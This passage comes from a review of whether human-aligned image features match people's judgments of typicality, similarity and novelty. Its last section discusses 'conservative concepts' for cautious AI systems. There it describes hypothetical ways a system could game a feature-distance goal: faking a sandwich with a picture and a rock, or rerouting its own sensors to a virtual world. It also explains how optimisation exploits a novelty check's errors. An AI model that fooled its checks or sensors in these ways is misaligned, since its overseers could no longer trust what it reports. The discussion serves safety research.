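A larger study, *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (Vemuri, Shah and Varma, 2024), compared models with people on 27 categories and found much weaker agreement. Its typicality scores came from an experiment in which 250 people listed as many members of a category as they could in 30 seconds. A robin's typicality as a bird was the share of people who listed it. For the vision models, the researchers averaged the features of at least 20 web pictures of each item and compared that average with the one for the whole category. For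 the language models, they did the same with the embeddings of the items' names.

| Type of model | Lowest average correlation with people | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Vision models | 0.015 | 0.146 |
| Language models | 0.094 | 0.429 |
| CLIP, depending on the method | 0.095 | 0.413 |

CLIP did best when it used the items' names, with or without pictures. The best pair of a vision model and a language model reached about 0.50, but the researchers fitted the two models' weights to the same typicality data, which can only raise the score.

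The two studies probably differ partly because they asked people different questions. The birds people name in 30 seconds depend on how often they read and talk about each bird, as well as on how birdlike it is. Language models learn from similar text, but a picture of a robin doesn't show how often people mention robins. Lake and colleagues' raters instead judged the photographs themselves.

Vemuri and colleagues also found that results from single pictures were unstable. With VGG-19 and the bird category, the correlation was 0.242 when they averaged many pictures of each bird. When they instead picked one picture of each bird at random, the correlation averaged 0.094 over 100 trials and ranged from −0.247 to 0.469. This is a problem for novelty detection, because a system usually has to score one image at a time.

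Neither study tested which rule people use to judge typicality. Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, compared three:

- On the prototype account, a typical dog is close to the average dog.
- On the exemplar account, it lies in a region with many known dogs, which is close to the idea behind a nearest-neighbour novelty score.
- On the decision-bound account, it lies far along the direction that separates dogs from other categories, even if few dogs are there.

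They combined each account with the features of each of five Vision Transformers, giving 15 models. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which people saw five pictures from a category and picked the most and the least typical. Each model gave every picture a typicality score $S$, and the predicted probability that people would pick $a$ as the most typical and $b$ as the least was proportional to $e^{S_a - S_b}$. There are 20 possible answers, so random guessing is right 5% of the time.

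The best model combined the prototype account with an ImageNet classifier's features. It predicted 15.3% of the answers, a little over a third of the way from chance to the noise ceiling of 32.75%, but it wasn't significantly better than every other model. The decision-bound models were the best at naming a picture's category, but this didn't make them better at predicting typicality. Simulations showed that the 15 models make different predictions, so more data might reveal which rule people use.

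Even a perfect model of how typical things are of their category would not be a model of how strange people find them. Penguins are untypical birds, but few adults find a picture of one strange. Typicality does not account for how familiar people are with a category or with its untypical members. A robin wearing a dinner jacket is also strange, but that has little to do with how typical a bird it is.

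### What people remember

Memory experiments are another indirect test. If people remember what stands out, images that lie far from the others in a good feature space should be easier to remember.

Kramer (2022), in *The Features that Drive the Memorability of Objects*, tested this on all 26,107 photographs in THINGS. A total of 13,946 people watched streams of images and pressed a key when one repeated. An image's memorability was the share of people who recognised its repetition minus the share who wrongly thought they had seen it before. Kramer measured each photograph's typicality in a space of 49 dimensions fitted to human odd-one-out choices, where a squirrel photograph was more typical the more strongly it correlated with the other squirrel photographs.

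Kramer reports that more typical photographs were easier to remember, with a correlation of 0.309 between typicality and memorability and a p-value of 6.1 × 10⁻⁷ (the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no relationship). With 26,107 images, however, that p-value corresponds to a correlation of about 0.031, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The same error seems to affect the result for people's own ratings of how typical an object is of its broad category. The reported correlation is 0.139 with a p-value of 0.576, but that p-value corresponds to a correlation of about 0.014 across the 1,619 objects that belong to a category.

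If this is right, typicality accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in the memorability of the photographs. This would also explain why the less typical photographs were the more memorable ones for about half of the kinds of object (917 of 1,854). Kramer's examples are coats, with a correlation of 0.857, and handles, with a correlation of −0.798. However, there are only about 14 photographs of each object, so across all the objects one would expect one or two correlations this extreme by chance.

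The 49 dimensions predicted memorability much better when Kramer fitted a separate weight to each one. They then explained 38.5% of the variation between kinds of object, or about 62% of the variation that could be explained given the noise in the memory scores. The human-derived space therefore contains much of the information about what people remember, but an object's distance from its own kind does not capture it. Similarly, nearest-neighbour distances in DINO's features mostly missed facial expressions.

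*The Features Underlying the Memorability of Objects* (Kramer, Hebart and colleagues, 2022), a preprint of the same study, concludes that typicality alone cannot account for memorability. The results are clearer for other kinds of picture. *Untypical scene exemplars are easier to remember, but harder to categorize* reports that people categorised typical scenes faster and more accurately but remembered them less well.

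Simpson and colleagues offer an explanation that might reconcile these results. They argue that an image is memorable because it differs from the other images in the experiment, not because of a fixed property of the image. Someone viewing random THINGS photographs sees few coats and many other objects. Whether a coat stands out depends mostly on how it compares with those other objects, but Kramer's measure of typicality compared it only with other coats.

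To test their idea, Simpson and colleagues chose photographs from across Kramer's memorability range and varied how many similar images appeared with them in lists of 40. The most memorable target shared the list with eight similar images, and the least memorable with none. The memorability ranking reversed, and the old and new scores correlated at −0.50. If memorability were a fixed property of an image, the ranking would have stayed the same. Random errors in the old scores could have weakened the correlation towards zero, but could not have made it negative.

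A second experiment used two sets of 1,600 images from THINGS. One kept the original mix of objects, and the other was changed to have a smaller share of objects from crowded parts of the feature space. Features that had predicted good memory in the full collection tended to predict poor memory in the changed set. In THINGS, for example, animals are scarce compared with how finely people distinguish them, so each one stands out, and adding more animals removes their memory advantage.

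These experiments resemble the case of Ann and Ben, except that the researchers control what people see. The similarity between any two photographs stays the same, but the surrounding images change which photographs people remember. Simpson and colleagues measure an item's summed similarity to everything else in the set, which is the familiarity from the Ann and Ben example before dividing by the number of items seen.

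Memory is still only a rough guide to strangeness. *Tell me why*, a review of research on memory for events, reports that people are poor at predicting what they will remember. They expect beautiful and interesting pictures to be memorable, but such judgments correlate only weakly with actual memory. Ratings of how strange a picture looks might also correlate only weakly with how well people remember it.

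### Asking people how novel an image looks

Many researchers measure novelty by feature distance, without asking people to rate it. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (2026) embeds images and prompts with OpenCLIP and trains a second model to estimate how common each part of the feature space is. It defines an image's novelty as the inverse of its estimated probability. The paper cautions that this captures only statistical rarity, and that a rare image may have no aesthetic or semantic value. *Lines Are Ideas* (2026) measures novelty as the distance between an original image and a creative version of it. It scores appropriateness separately, so that an incoherent image does not count as creative just because it is far from the original.

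*Estimating Image Creativity* (Chhetri, Healey and Baghbanijam, 2026) provides a more direct test by comparing people's novelty ratings with an anomaly detector's output. Eleven people rated 45 images from 1 to 7. The instructions defined novelty as how new or unique an image feels compared with everyday life. The images' average ratings ranged from 1 to 5.

The detector, which uses an algorithm called mean-shift to find outliers, took CIFAR-10 as its set of normal images. If its scores tracked people's ratings, they would rise with the novelty level:

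| Average novelty rating | Average anomaly score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

The images that people found most novel had the lowest average anomaly score. The only high average, at level 3, is probably due to a single image. The highest score of any image was 2.32, and that image must have been at level 3 because the standard deviations at the other levels are small.

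Chhetri and colleagues also tried a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text. They asked people how they had judged novelty, and people mentioned whether the image was familiar or unique, whether its background was plain or real, and whether it was a photograph or something artificial. The researchers wrote these criteria into a prompt and had OpenAI's o3 model score each image from 1 to 100. They then converted the scores to the five levels, and the model's level matched people's for 49% of the images.

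They also calculated a relative accuracy, which gives partial credit for near misses. If $h$ is the human level and $m$ is the model's, it is

$$1 - \frac{|m-h|}{\max(h-1,\;5-h)}$$

The model scored 77% on this measure, above the 70% the researchers had set as acceptable. But the measure is lenient, because a program that always answered 3 would score about 67% if the images were spread evenly over the five levels. The 49% rate of exact matches is more informative, since random guessing among five levels gives 20%.

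In a second experiment, 20 new people rated the same 45 images. This time the model gave exactly the same level as they did for 67% of the images, with a relative accuracy of 90%. One passage in the paper mentions dropping the criterion about backgrounds from the prompt between experiments, while another describes the prompt as identical. Either way, the researchers never tested the novelty prompt on images that hadn't been used to write it.

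Chhetri and colleagues conclude that anomaly detection fails because it computes statistical patterns from pixels, whereas novelty depends on how rare something is in everyday life. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the detector had no information about everyday life. Its reference set, CIFAR-10, contains small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. A plate on a kitchen table is unlike any of them, although people see one every day. The detector's failure would be strong evidence about its features only if the reference set had consisted of ordinary scenes. The vision-language model, by contrast, had learned from a vast range of images and text, and its prompt contained the raters' reasons.

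The same method worked less well for surprise, which is arguably closer to strangeness. The researchers defined surprise as how unexpected or implausible an image feels, and used AI-generated pictures that ranged from a plate with a spoon to a frog playing the guitar. They again built the prompt from people's explanations. The model chose the same level as people for only 13% of the images, which is no better than guessing among six levels, although its relative accuracy was 76%. So the evidence that a prompted model can judge strangeness is limited to one set of 45 images and one definition of novelty.

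The success of a prompted or trained model also doesn't show that distances between features reflect people's judgments. In *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026), people viewed and rated photographs of Berlin streets while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Models that used the features of 17 networks and simpler image descriptions predicted ratings of new scenes well. But the feature sets that predicted ratings better did not reliably match the distances in the brain recordings more closely, and none got more than about halfway to the noise ceiling on that match. The paper concludes that predicting ratings well does not justify treating distances between features as facts about human perception. A model trained on ratings can learn which features matter, which a novelty score based only on distances cannot do.

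### Human-aligned and ordinary features

The most useful test would compare people's ratings of how strange inputs look with a network's novelty scores before and after the network is aligned with human similarity judgments. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. The anomaly benchmarks compare aligned and unaligned features, but they label items only by category.

The closest work on the human side is by Simpson and colleagues, who compared a space of 49 dimensions fitted to human odd-one-out choices with a feature space derived from recordings of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. For each feature, they checked whether images that scored high on it tended to be memorable and whether those images lay in a crowded part of the space. If crowding makes images forgettable, memorability and crowding should be negatively correlated across features.

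| Images | Human similarity space | Macaque space |
|---|---|---|
| All of THINGS | −0.61 | −0.30 |
| Subset with the original mix | −0.89 | −0.63 |
| Subset with a changed mix | −0.75 | −0.45 |

The human space did better on all three sets, as expected if human-like distances better predict what stands out to people. But the test favoured the human space, because the researchers used it to build the changed subset and because the macaque recordings are noisier. Macaque neurons are also a poor substitute for an image network with unaligned features.

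Inbar and Golan come closer to the comparison on the network side, since they tried to improve their models by reweighting the features to fit people's typicality choices. The new weights did not improve predictions for pictures left out of the fitting, despite efforts to limit overfitting. They suggest this may be because each category had only one set of five pictures. Weights fitted to human similarity judgments might transfer better, because those judgments are much more plentiful than typicality choices, but Inbar and Golan did not try this.

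## Does the match hold for other people, other contexts and new kinds of input?

The human answers used to align networks come from particular people, who mostly answered one kind of question about photographs of everyday objects. The same people might answer differently in another context, other people might disagree with them, and a new input might not resemble any of the photographs. A novelty score built on human-aligned features depends on the match holding across all of these changes.

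### Judgments that depend on direction

Distance is the same in both directions (symmetry), and a route through a third point is never shorter than the direct one (the triangle inequality). Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that human similarity judgments violate symmetry and cast doubt on the triangle inequality. His example for the triangle inequality was that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

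His evidence on symmetry came mainly from 21 pairs of countries, with one country in each pair more prominent than the other. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two groups of 77 students then rated the pairs on a 20-point scale, with the countries in opposite orders. Average ratings were higher when the question asked how similar the less prominent country was to the more prominent one.

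The same thing happened in a task without ratings. Thirty-two people saw two block letters in quick succession, one of them the standard, and judged whether they were identical. They wrongly answered "the same" 17.1% of the time when the standard had all the other letter's strokes and more, as E does compared with F, but 12.4% of the time when the roles were reversed.

Tversky's explanation treats each item as a set of features. The similarity of $a$ to $b$ is

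$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A\cap B) - \alpha f(A-B) - \beta f(B-A)$$

Here $A\cap B$ contains the features that the two items share, $A-B$ those that only $a$ has, and $B-A$ those that only $b$ has. The function $f$ measures how noticeable a set of features is, and the other three symbols are weights. When people ask how similar $a$ is to $b$, they focus on $a$, so $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$.

Suppose that two items share five equally noticeable features, and that $a$ has two of its own and $b$ has six. Let the weights be 1 for shared features, 0.75 for features that only the first item has, and 0.25 for features that only the second has. The similarity of $a$ to $b$ is then 5 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 2, while the similarity of $b$ to $a$ is 5 − 4.5 − 0.5 = 0.

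This matters for novelty because people usually compare the new thing with the familiar one. If Tversky's account applies, a feature that the new thing adds should count for more than one it lacks. A bicycle with a propeller should seem stranger than a bicycle without a saddle, even if propellers and saddles are equally noticeable. Cosine and Euclidean distance are the same whichever item is new. But Tversky did not test judgments of novelty.

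### Judgments that depend on context

Tversky also asked students which of three countries was most similar to Austria. Two groups of 35 saw lists that differed in only one country.

| Countries on the list | Chose Sweden (%) | Chose Hungary (%) | Chose the third country (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Hungary, Poland | 49 | 36 | 15 |
| Sweden, Hungary, Norway | 14 | 60 | 26 |

Tversky explained the reversal by how people group the countries. Austria seems to belong with Sweden when the other two countries are Poland and Hungary. When Norway replaces Poland, Sweden and Norway form a pair and Austria goes with Hungary. Across 20 such pairs of lists, the average shift in people's choices was nine percentage points.

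A simpler explanation for much of the Austrian result is that many people who would have chosen Sweden may have chosen Norway instead. On the second list, the two countries together got 40% of the choices, not far below Sweden's 49% on the first. FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an entry in a catalogue of replication studies, lists a 2014 replication by Evers and Lakens as having mixed results. They found an average effect of 4.75%, but after they ruled out this kind of vote-splitting, the effect was only 0.41% and not statistically significant.

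Another of Tversky's experiments avoids this problem because nobody had to choose between options. People rated the similarity of neighbouring countries, such as Italy and Switzerland. They gave higher ratings on average when the list mixed European and American pairs than when every pair came from the same continent. People presumably notice that two countries are both European more easily when other countries on the list are not. The effect only just reached statistical significance, so these experiments alone do not firmly establish that context affects similarity judgments.

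### Reweighting the space for each context

Robert Nosofsky's reply to Tversky kept the idea of distance but let the importance of each dimension vary:

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k (a_k-b_k)^2}$$

The positions $a_k$ and $b_k$ stay fixed, while the weights $w_k$ depend on what people attend to. Cuba can be close to Jamaica when geography has most of the weight and close to Russia when politics does. Nosofsky, in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, placed 16 simple stimuli on a map according to how often people confused them. The same map accurately predicted how people sorted the stimuli in four categorisation tasks, as long as the weights could change between tasks.

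Changing the weights can also change which of two things is more novel. In the earlier shape and colour example, item X was more novel than item Y when the weight on colour was above 1/3. The same person might give colour a weight above 1/3 when choosing paint and below 1/3 when choosing a spanner. No fixed set of features would rank X and Y correctly in both cases. Changing the weights does not by itself explain asymmetry, since a weighted distance is still the same in both directions.

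The layer that best matches human judgments also seems to depend on the task. Heinen, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Task-relevant representational spaces in human memory traces*, had 102 people compare pairs of animal photographs on either visual or conceptual dimensions. Similarities in four of AlexNet's five convolutional layers, which come early in the network, matched the visual ratings better than the conceptual ones. AlexNet's final layer and a language model matched the conceptual ratings better. These correlations were all weak, averaging 0.13 or less, but they suggest that the best layer for a novelty score depends on whether the score is meant to detect visual or conceptual strangeness.

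### Building context into a network's similarities

*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* applies Nosofsky's idea to modern networks. The data come from Brett Roads and Bradley Love, who showed people a query photograph surrounded by eight others and asked for the two most similar to it. The researchers made six triplets from each trial by combining the two chosen photographs with each of the six rejected ones. In each triplet, the rejected photograph counts as the odd one out, and the query is the context. The researchers used about a million triplets for training and 125,710 for the final test.

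The similarity of images $i$ and $j$ in context $c$ is

$$s_{ij|c} = \tilde x_i^{\top} A_c\,\tilde x_j$$

Here $\tilde x_i$ is the network's embedding after a linear transform, scaled to length 1. A small added layer computes the matrix $A_c$ from the query's embedding. If $A_c$ were the identity matrix, the formula would give the ordinary cosine similarity. If it were a diagonal matrix with different entries, it would weight each feature separately, as Nosofsky did. The full matrix can stretch or shrink the space in any direction.

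One triplet shows a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model without context picks the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. But the query was a deer, and the person who saw it picked the canoe. The context-sensitive model also picks the canoe, because the deer makes the horse matter more than the cart.

The researchers tested three networks and the versions of them tuned with AligNet. These are the shares of triplets on which each version gave the human answer, in per cent:

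| Network | Unchanged | Linear transform, no context | Transform with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2, AligNet | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
| SigLIP | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| SigLIP, AligNet | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| ViT | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| ViT, AligNet | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |

Adding context improved on the transform alone by 7 to 10 percentage points. The gain was about as large for the AligNet versions as for the originals, so aligning a network with human judgments in general did not make up for the missing context.

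However, part of this gain follows from how the researchers built the triplets. The odd one out is always a photograph that someone rejected as less similar to the query, but the models without context never receive the query. A plain network could compare each of the three photographs with the query and reject the least similar, without any reweighting, but the study does not report how well this would work. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the query matters than that reweighting is the right way to use it.

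The researchers also point out that their method assumes the two chosen photographs are more like each other than like the rejected one. But someone shown a zebra might pick a horse and a striped deckchair, which have little in common.

To use this method for novelty detection, someone would have to decide what to use as the query. A kitchen knife is ordinary on a chopping board and alarming in a school bag, although it is equally similar to other knives in both places. A photograph of the surroundings might serve as the context, but the study tested only comparisons between images.

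### Whose judgments does the network match?

Networks usually learn from the pooled judgments of many people. Peterson's ratings are averages, and a model fitted to the THINGS data combines answers from thousands of people.

A blend can differ from everyone in it. Suppose one person judges mainly by colour and another mainly by shape, and both rate how similar three objects are to a red cup:

| Object | Judged by colour | Judged by shape | Average |
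|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Blue cup | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Orange mug | 6 | 6 | 6 |

On average, the orange mug is the most similar to the red cup, although neither person thinks so. If the red cup is the only familiar object, the average also makes the blue cup almost as familiar as the orange mug. The person who judges by colour would find the blue cup very strange, but a novelty score based on the average would barely reflect this. The noise ceiling does not help, since it does not distinguish lasting differences between people from careless answers.

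Specialists may share a sense of similarity that general-purpose models miss. In *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026) asked two panels of six experts to arrange short statements on a flat surface, 20 at a time, with similar ones close together. One panel arranged Danish statements about responsible AI and the future of welfare, and the other arranged descriptions of how US government agencies use AI. The researchers then compared the arrangements with the embeddings of 32 models.

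They measured how often two experts, or an expert and a model, agreed on which of two statements was closer to a third. The score is $2P-1$, where $P$ is the share of agreements, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They averaged it over a range of cut-offs that excluded near-ties. The best model scored below the experts' agreement with one another by 26.9 points on responsible AI, 18.2 on welfare and 16.1 on government uses. The gaps in $P$ are half as large. On responsible AI, two experts agreed about 82% of the time, and the best model agreed with an expert about 69% of the time.

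The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and experts. The researchers compared two experts only on cases that both had placed clearly, but compared a model with an expert wherever the expert's placement was clear. People probably agree more often when both are sure. As a second benchmark, the researchers fitted a single map to all the experts' arrangements, and it beat the best model by 13.5 to 29.9 points. This suggests that fixed positions could match the experts better than current embeddings do, although the researchers built and scored the map with the same arrangements.

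In one case, the experts placed a complaint about complicated central regulation closer to "It takes too long to revise the Budget Law" than to a statement about social inequality. The best model placed it closer to the statement about inequality. The experts knew that the Budget Law is a form of central regulation, but the model seems to have relied on the general topic. A novelty score based on such embeddings could therefore be high for a familiar problem because someone had worded it differently.

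Rystrøm and colleagues describe their panels as small and homogeneous. Five of the six Danish experts worked at the same political think tank, and all six were between 25 and 35. The study had no comparison group of non-experts, so it cannot show how much experts differ from other people. It also did not test whether a different panel of experts would arrange the same statements in the same way.

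People also differ in what they find typical. In *Enhanced and idiosyncratic neural representations of personally typical scenes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked people to draw typical examples of six kinds of room, including a kitchen, a bedroom and an office, without drawing their own rooms. The researchers turned the drawings into computer-generated scenes in a uniform style, to remove differences in drawing skill, and showed them briefly to the participants. People were better at naming the kind of room in scenes based on their own drawings than in scenes based on other people's drawings or on photographs they had copied. The comparison with copied photographs shows that having drawn a scene before does not explain the advantage.

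Wang and colleagues also recorded electrical activity in the participants' brains and used RSA to compare it with a network trained to recognise scenes. The network's last two layers matched a person's brain activity less well for scenes based on that person's own drawings, which they found most typical, than for the other scenes. The study didn't measure how strange the scenes looked, and nobody had aligned the network with human judgments, but the result is still a reason to expect that one shared set of features, or one shared reference set, will fit some individuals badly.

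None of these studies compares people from different cultures. Tversky's account suggests that culture could matter, because the direction of an asymmetry depends on which item is more prominent. His students were Israeli, and students who knew North Korea better than China might have answered some questions the opposite way.

### Distances that the human data do not fix

Even if a network agreed with people on every triplet of THINGS photographs, its distances could be almost anything for other kinds of input.

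Suppose a network has a feature that responds only to X-ray images, so it is zero for every photograph in THINGS. One transform multiplies this feature by 0.1 and another by 10. Both predict the same answer for every THINGS triplet, so THINGS data cannot show which is better. But an X-ray with a value of 1 on this feature lies 0.1 from the THINGS photographs along that axis under the first transform and 10 under the second. Someone trying to fool the network can search for inputs that activate such features, and an ordinary new input can also activate one by chance.

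Real features are rarely exactly zero on everyday photographs, but the human answers still leave much of the transform undetermined. A space of 49 dimensions can describe most of what people's odd-one-out choices reveal, while a transform can have hundreds of thousands of entries. The penalty determines the rest. The gLocal penalty keeps the new space close to the old one, so the original network largely determines how far an X-ray is from other images.

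AligNet's triplets cover more kinds of photograph, but their similarity labels come from a teacher network rather than from people. Outside the THINGS objects, those labels are extrapolations by the teacher network.

A linear transform also cannot recover information that the network has discarded. If two inputs have the same embedding $x$, the transform maps both to $Wx+b$. If their embeddings differ slightly, it can magnify the difference, but it magnifies any irrelevant variation in the same direction by the same amount. Missing concepts may be why the gLocal transform did not consistently help networks trained on ImageNet labels. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* also warns that some important human concepts may be missing from both the 1,854 photographs and the pretrained features. If so, neither more fitting nor a better penalty would recover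 them.

Retraining the whole network could add such features, but only if the training data require them. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* compared an image classifier's dimensions with people's and found that many of the classifier's dimensions looked interpretable and human-like. When compared directly, though, they only approximated the human dimensions and followed a single property less consistently. Such a dimension might work well for everyday objects and still respond unpredictably to unusual ones.

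### Does alignment carry over to other datasets?

The gLocal transform carries over to photographs that weren't used to fit it. The researchers split the THINGS objects into two groups so that the test triplets showed no objects from the training triplets. They also used RSA to compare the transformed features with three other collections of human judgments. Two are the sets of on-screen arrangements described earlier, collected by Marcie King, Radoslaw Cichy and their colleagues, and the third is from Peterson and colleagues. The table gives the correlations before and after the transform.

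| Network | King | Cichy | Peterson |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.386 → 0.645 | 0.557 → 0.716 | 0.364 → 0.705 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.355 → 0.637 | 0.363 → 0.732 | 0.260 → 0.688 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on 2 billion images | 0.292 → 0.613 | 0.395 → 0.718 | 0.314 → 0.660 |

All nine correlations rose substantially, and the differences between networks shrank. On Cichy's photographs, for example, the correlations ranged from 0.363 to 0.557 before the transform and from 0.716 to 0.732 after it. The transform was trained on odd-one-out choices but also improved the match with on-screen arrangements, so it learned more than patterns specific to one kind of experiment.

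The gains probably depend on the range of objects in THINGS. Peterson's weights, fitted to one kind of thing at a time, did not carry over to other kinds. THINGS covers many categories, including most of the kinds of thing in the other three collections. The correlations therefore show that alignment extends to new pictures of familiar kinds of object. They provide little evidence about whether it extends to X-rays, satellite images or objects that nobody has seen before.

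### Objects that are new to everyone

Ann and Ben disagreed about the cat because they had seen different animals. Using objects that don't exist can reduce such differences in experience. Cooper, Colton and colleagues (2023), in *Standardised images of novel objects created with generative adversarial networks*, made IMAGINE, a collection of pictures of 400 invented objects and 400 familiar ones. They used a website that can blend different kinds of image, such as a dog and a toaster. They started with 761 candidates and removed those that were unclear or too much like an everyday object.

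They then asked 390 adults in the United States to rate 100 pictures each, half of them showing invented objects, on a scale from 1 (not at all familiar) to 7 (extremely familiar). The median rating was 2.19 for the invented objects and 6.26 for the familiar ones. The published test statistic implies that the average ratings separate the two groups with an AUROC of 99.9%. People found the two groups of objects about equally interesting, so interest does not explain the difference.

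A researcher could therefore use the familiar objects as a reference set and score the invented ones, first with a network's features and then with human-aligned features. Cooper and colleagues did not test networks in this way. People's familiarity ratings would define what counts as novel, which would avoid a weakness of the usual anomaly benchmarks.

A high AUROC on this test could still reflect differences other than familiarity. The two groups have matching size, contrast, brightness and colourfulness, but the invented objects are more complex, less symmetrical, and have more edges and higher entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the brightness of the pixels is. By the same calculation as before, entropy alone separates the groups with an AUROC of about 76%. The familiar objects are also mostly shown in photographs, while a program generated the invented ones, so a network might detect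 traces of the program instead of unfamiliarity.

Ranking the 400 invented objects among themselves would be more informative. The dataset includes each object's average familiarity rating, and all the invented objects come from the same kind of program. If aligned features followed those ratings more closely than the original features did, that would be evidence that human similarity judgments help with things nobody has seen before. However, most of the invented objects seemed unfamiliar, so the ratings may cover too narrow a range for a clear result.

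The test would also apply to only one population. Cooper and colleagues expect people in most cultures to find the invented objects less familiar, but caution that the size of the difference could vary. They had already left out familiar objects highly specific to one culture, such as American football helmets. People from different countries would be most likely to disagree about how strange those objects are.

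## Would human-aligned features make a cautious AI system safer?

One way to make an AI system cautious is to have it act only on cases that closely resemble ones people have approved. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) includes this among eight research problems in AI safety, under the name "conservative concepts". The problem is how to train a classifier that learns useful concepts but excludes very atypical examples.

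Their example is a system that learns to make screwdrivers from 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other things. The simplest rule that separates the two sets may also cover extremely tiny screwdrivers, which could be cheaper and easier to make. A rule that covers only the 10,000 approved screwdrivers is too narrow, because the system cannot copy any of them exactly and so could never make another. A conservative rule would fall between these two and lead the system to make a fairly average screwdriver.

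*Conservative concept boundary*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, shows the same trade-off with numbers. Suppose a person approves 3, 5, 13 and 19 and rejects 4, 14 and 28. "All odd numbers" fits these answers but admits −1 and 9 to the power of 999. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is nearly as simple and admits only nine numbers, while "prime numbers from 3 to 19" admits seven. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is the most cautious, but it is a list, not a simple rule.

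The danger comes from a system that searches hard for the best option. Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system optimising a function of only some variables will often push the others to extreme values. According to Arbital, one very early proposal was to teach an AI system what people want by training it on smiling faces. The classic objection is that the system might fill the world with microscopic smiley faces, since many more of them would fit than real faces. A conservative system would accept only smiles on human heads.

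Caution can also apply to how a system carries out a task. A conservative system asked for a burrito would buy ingredients and cook them, because people usually make burritos that way. If an unusual method had fewer side effects, the system could flag the unusual step and ask the user to check it.

One reader of the Arbital entry asked whether this was just a classifier that avoids false positives. The reply was that the training examples may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed, so the system cannot work out what people meant from the examples alone and has to stay very close to the approved ones.

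### The argument for aligned features

A system like this needs a way to measure closeness, and human-aligned features could supply one. The approved examples would be the reference set, and the system would refer any case with a high novelty score to a person. The argument that this makes the system safer has four premises:

1. Distance in a network's feature space is a suitable measure of how close a case is to the approved examples.
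2. If the features match human similarity judgments, the cases far from the approved examples are the ones people would find strange.
3. This remains true when the system searches through many options for the best one.
4. The cases people would find strange are the ones the system should refer to a person.

The second premise is still mostly untested, and the other three can fail even if it is true.

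### What the distance is between

Taylor and colleagues themselves propose measuring closeness in a feature space. Their system has the goal of putting a sandwich in a room. It has one example $G$ of a state of the world in which the goal is met, and a function $\phi$ that turns any state $S$ into a short list of numbers. The value of a state is

$$U(S) = -\lVert\phi(S)-\phi(G)\rVert^2$$

This is a novelty score with a minus sign and a single familiar example.

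The system could cheat by putting a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale. The sensor readings would be the same as for a real sandwich, but moving the camera would reveal the paper. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest choosing features that help predict future observations, since such features would probably place the fake far from the real sandwich in feature space.

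A more capable system could get around this by unplugging its sensors and connecting them to a virtual world in which the sandwich is always there. All its future observations would then match those from a room with a sandwich, so the features could be identical. Taylor and colleagues suggest requiring the features to change slowly. Just before it enters the virtual world, the system could still find that there is no sandwich, so that moment is far from $G$. If the features cannot change suddenly, the next moment must be far from $G$ too. They say the idea needs more theoretical and experimental work.

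The networks in alignment research mostly embed photographs, and people judge how similar the photographs are. Arbital points out that two burritos can look identical in an image although only one is poisonous, and concludes that a conservative boundary should enclose the causes of the images, not the images themselves. Features aligned on photographs measure similarity of appearance, so they can be only one part of a cautious AI system.

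### What a search does to a novelty score

A novelty score that is right about most cases can still fail when a system uses it while searching for the best option. Suppose a system generates 10,000 screwdriver designs, 9,900 ordinary and 100 bizarre but much cheaper to make. A novelty check has a 99% chance of catching each bizarre design.

If the system picks at random from the designs that pass, it makes a bizarre screwdriver about once in 10,000 times. If it picks the cheapest, it makes a bizarre one whenever at least one of the 100 gets through, which has a probability of

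$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

With 1,000 bizarre designs to choose from, the probability is above 99.99%. The check is equally accurate in every case, but choosing by price favours the designs on which it fails.

Sjögren and colleagues note that deep perceptual metrics are open to deliberate attack, but add that this is rarely a problem when nobody is malicious. That is reasonable when comparing two photographs. In a conservative system, however, the search for cheap designs can find the check's mistakes even if nobody is malicious. Arbital acknowledges that under its own proposal, even a simple and conservative concept might include some dangerous cases, and a powerful search might find them.

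Sucholutsky and Griffiths are more hopeful. An adversarial example can be seen as an object chosen to make a model and a person disagree as much as possible, and their theory predicts that closely aligned models will resist such examples. But they tested this prediction on photographs that happen to mislead most networks, not on images optimised against the models being tested. Alignment scores are also averages over triplets, so a network could agree with people on 99.9% of random triplets and still be badly wrong on one that an attacker's search finds.

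### Inputs with the same features

Two different inputs are metamers for a system if it processes them as the same. The term comes from colour vision, where physically different mixtures of light can look identical. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks by altering random noise step by step until a network's activations at a chosen layer nearly matched its activations for a natural photograph. They kept the resulting image only if the match was far better than for random pairs of photographs and the network gave the image the same label as the original photograph.

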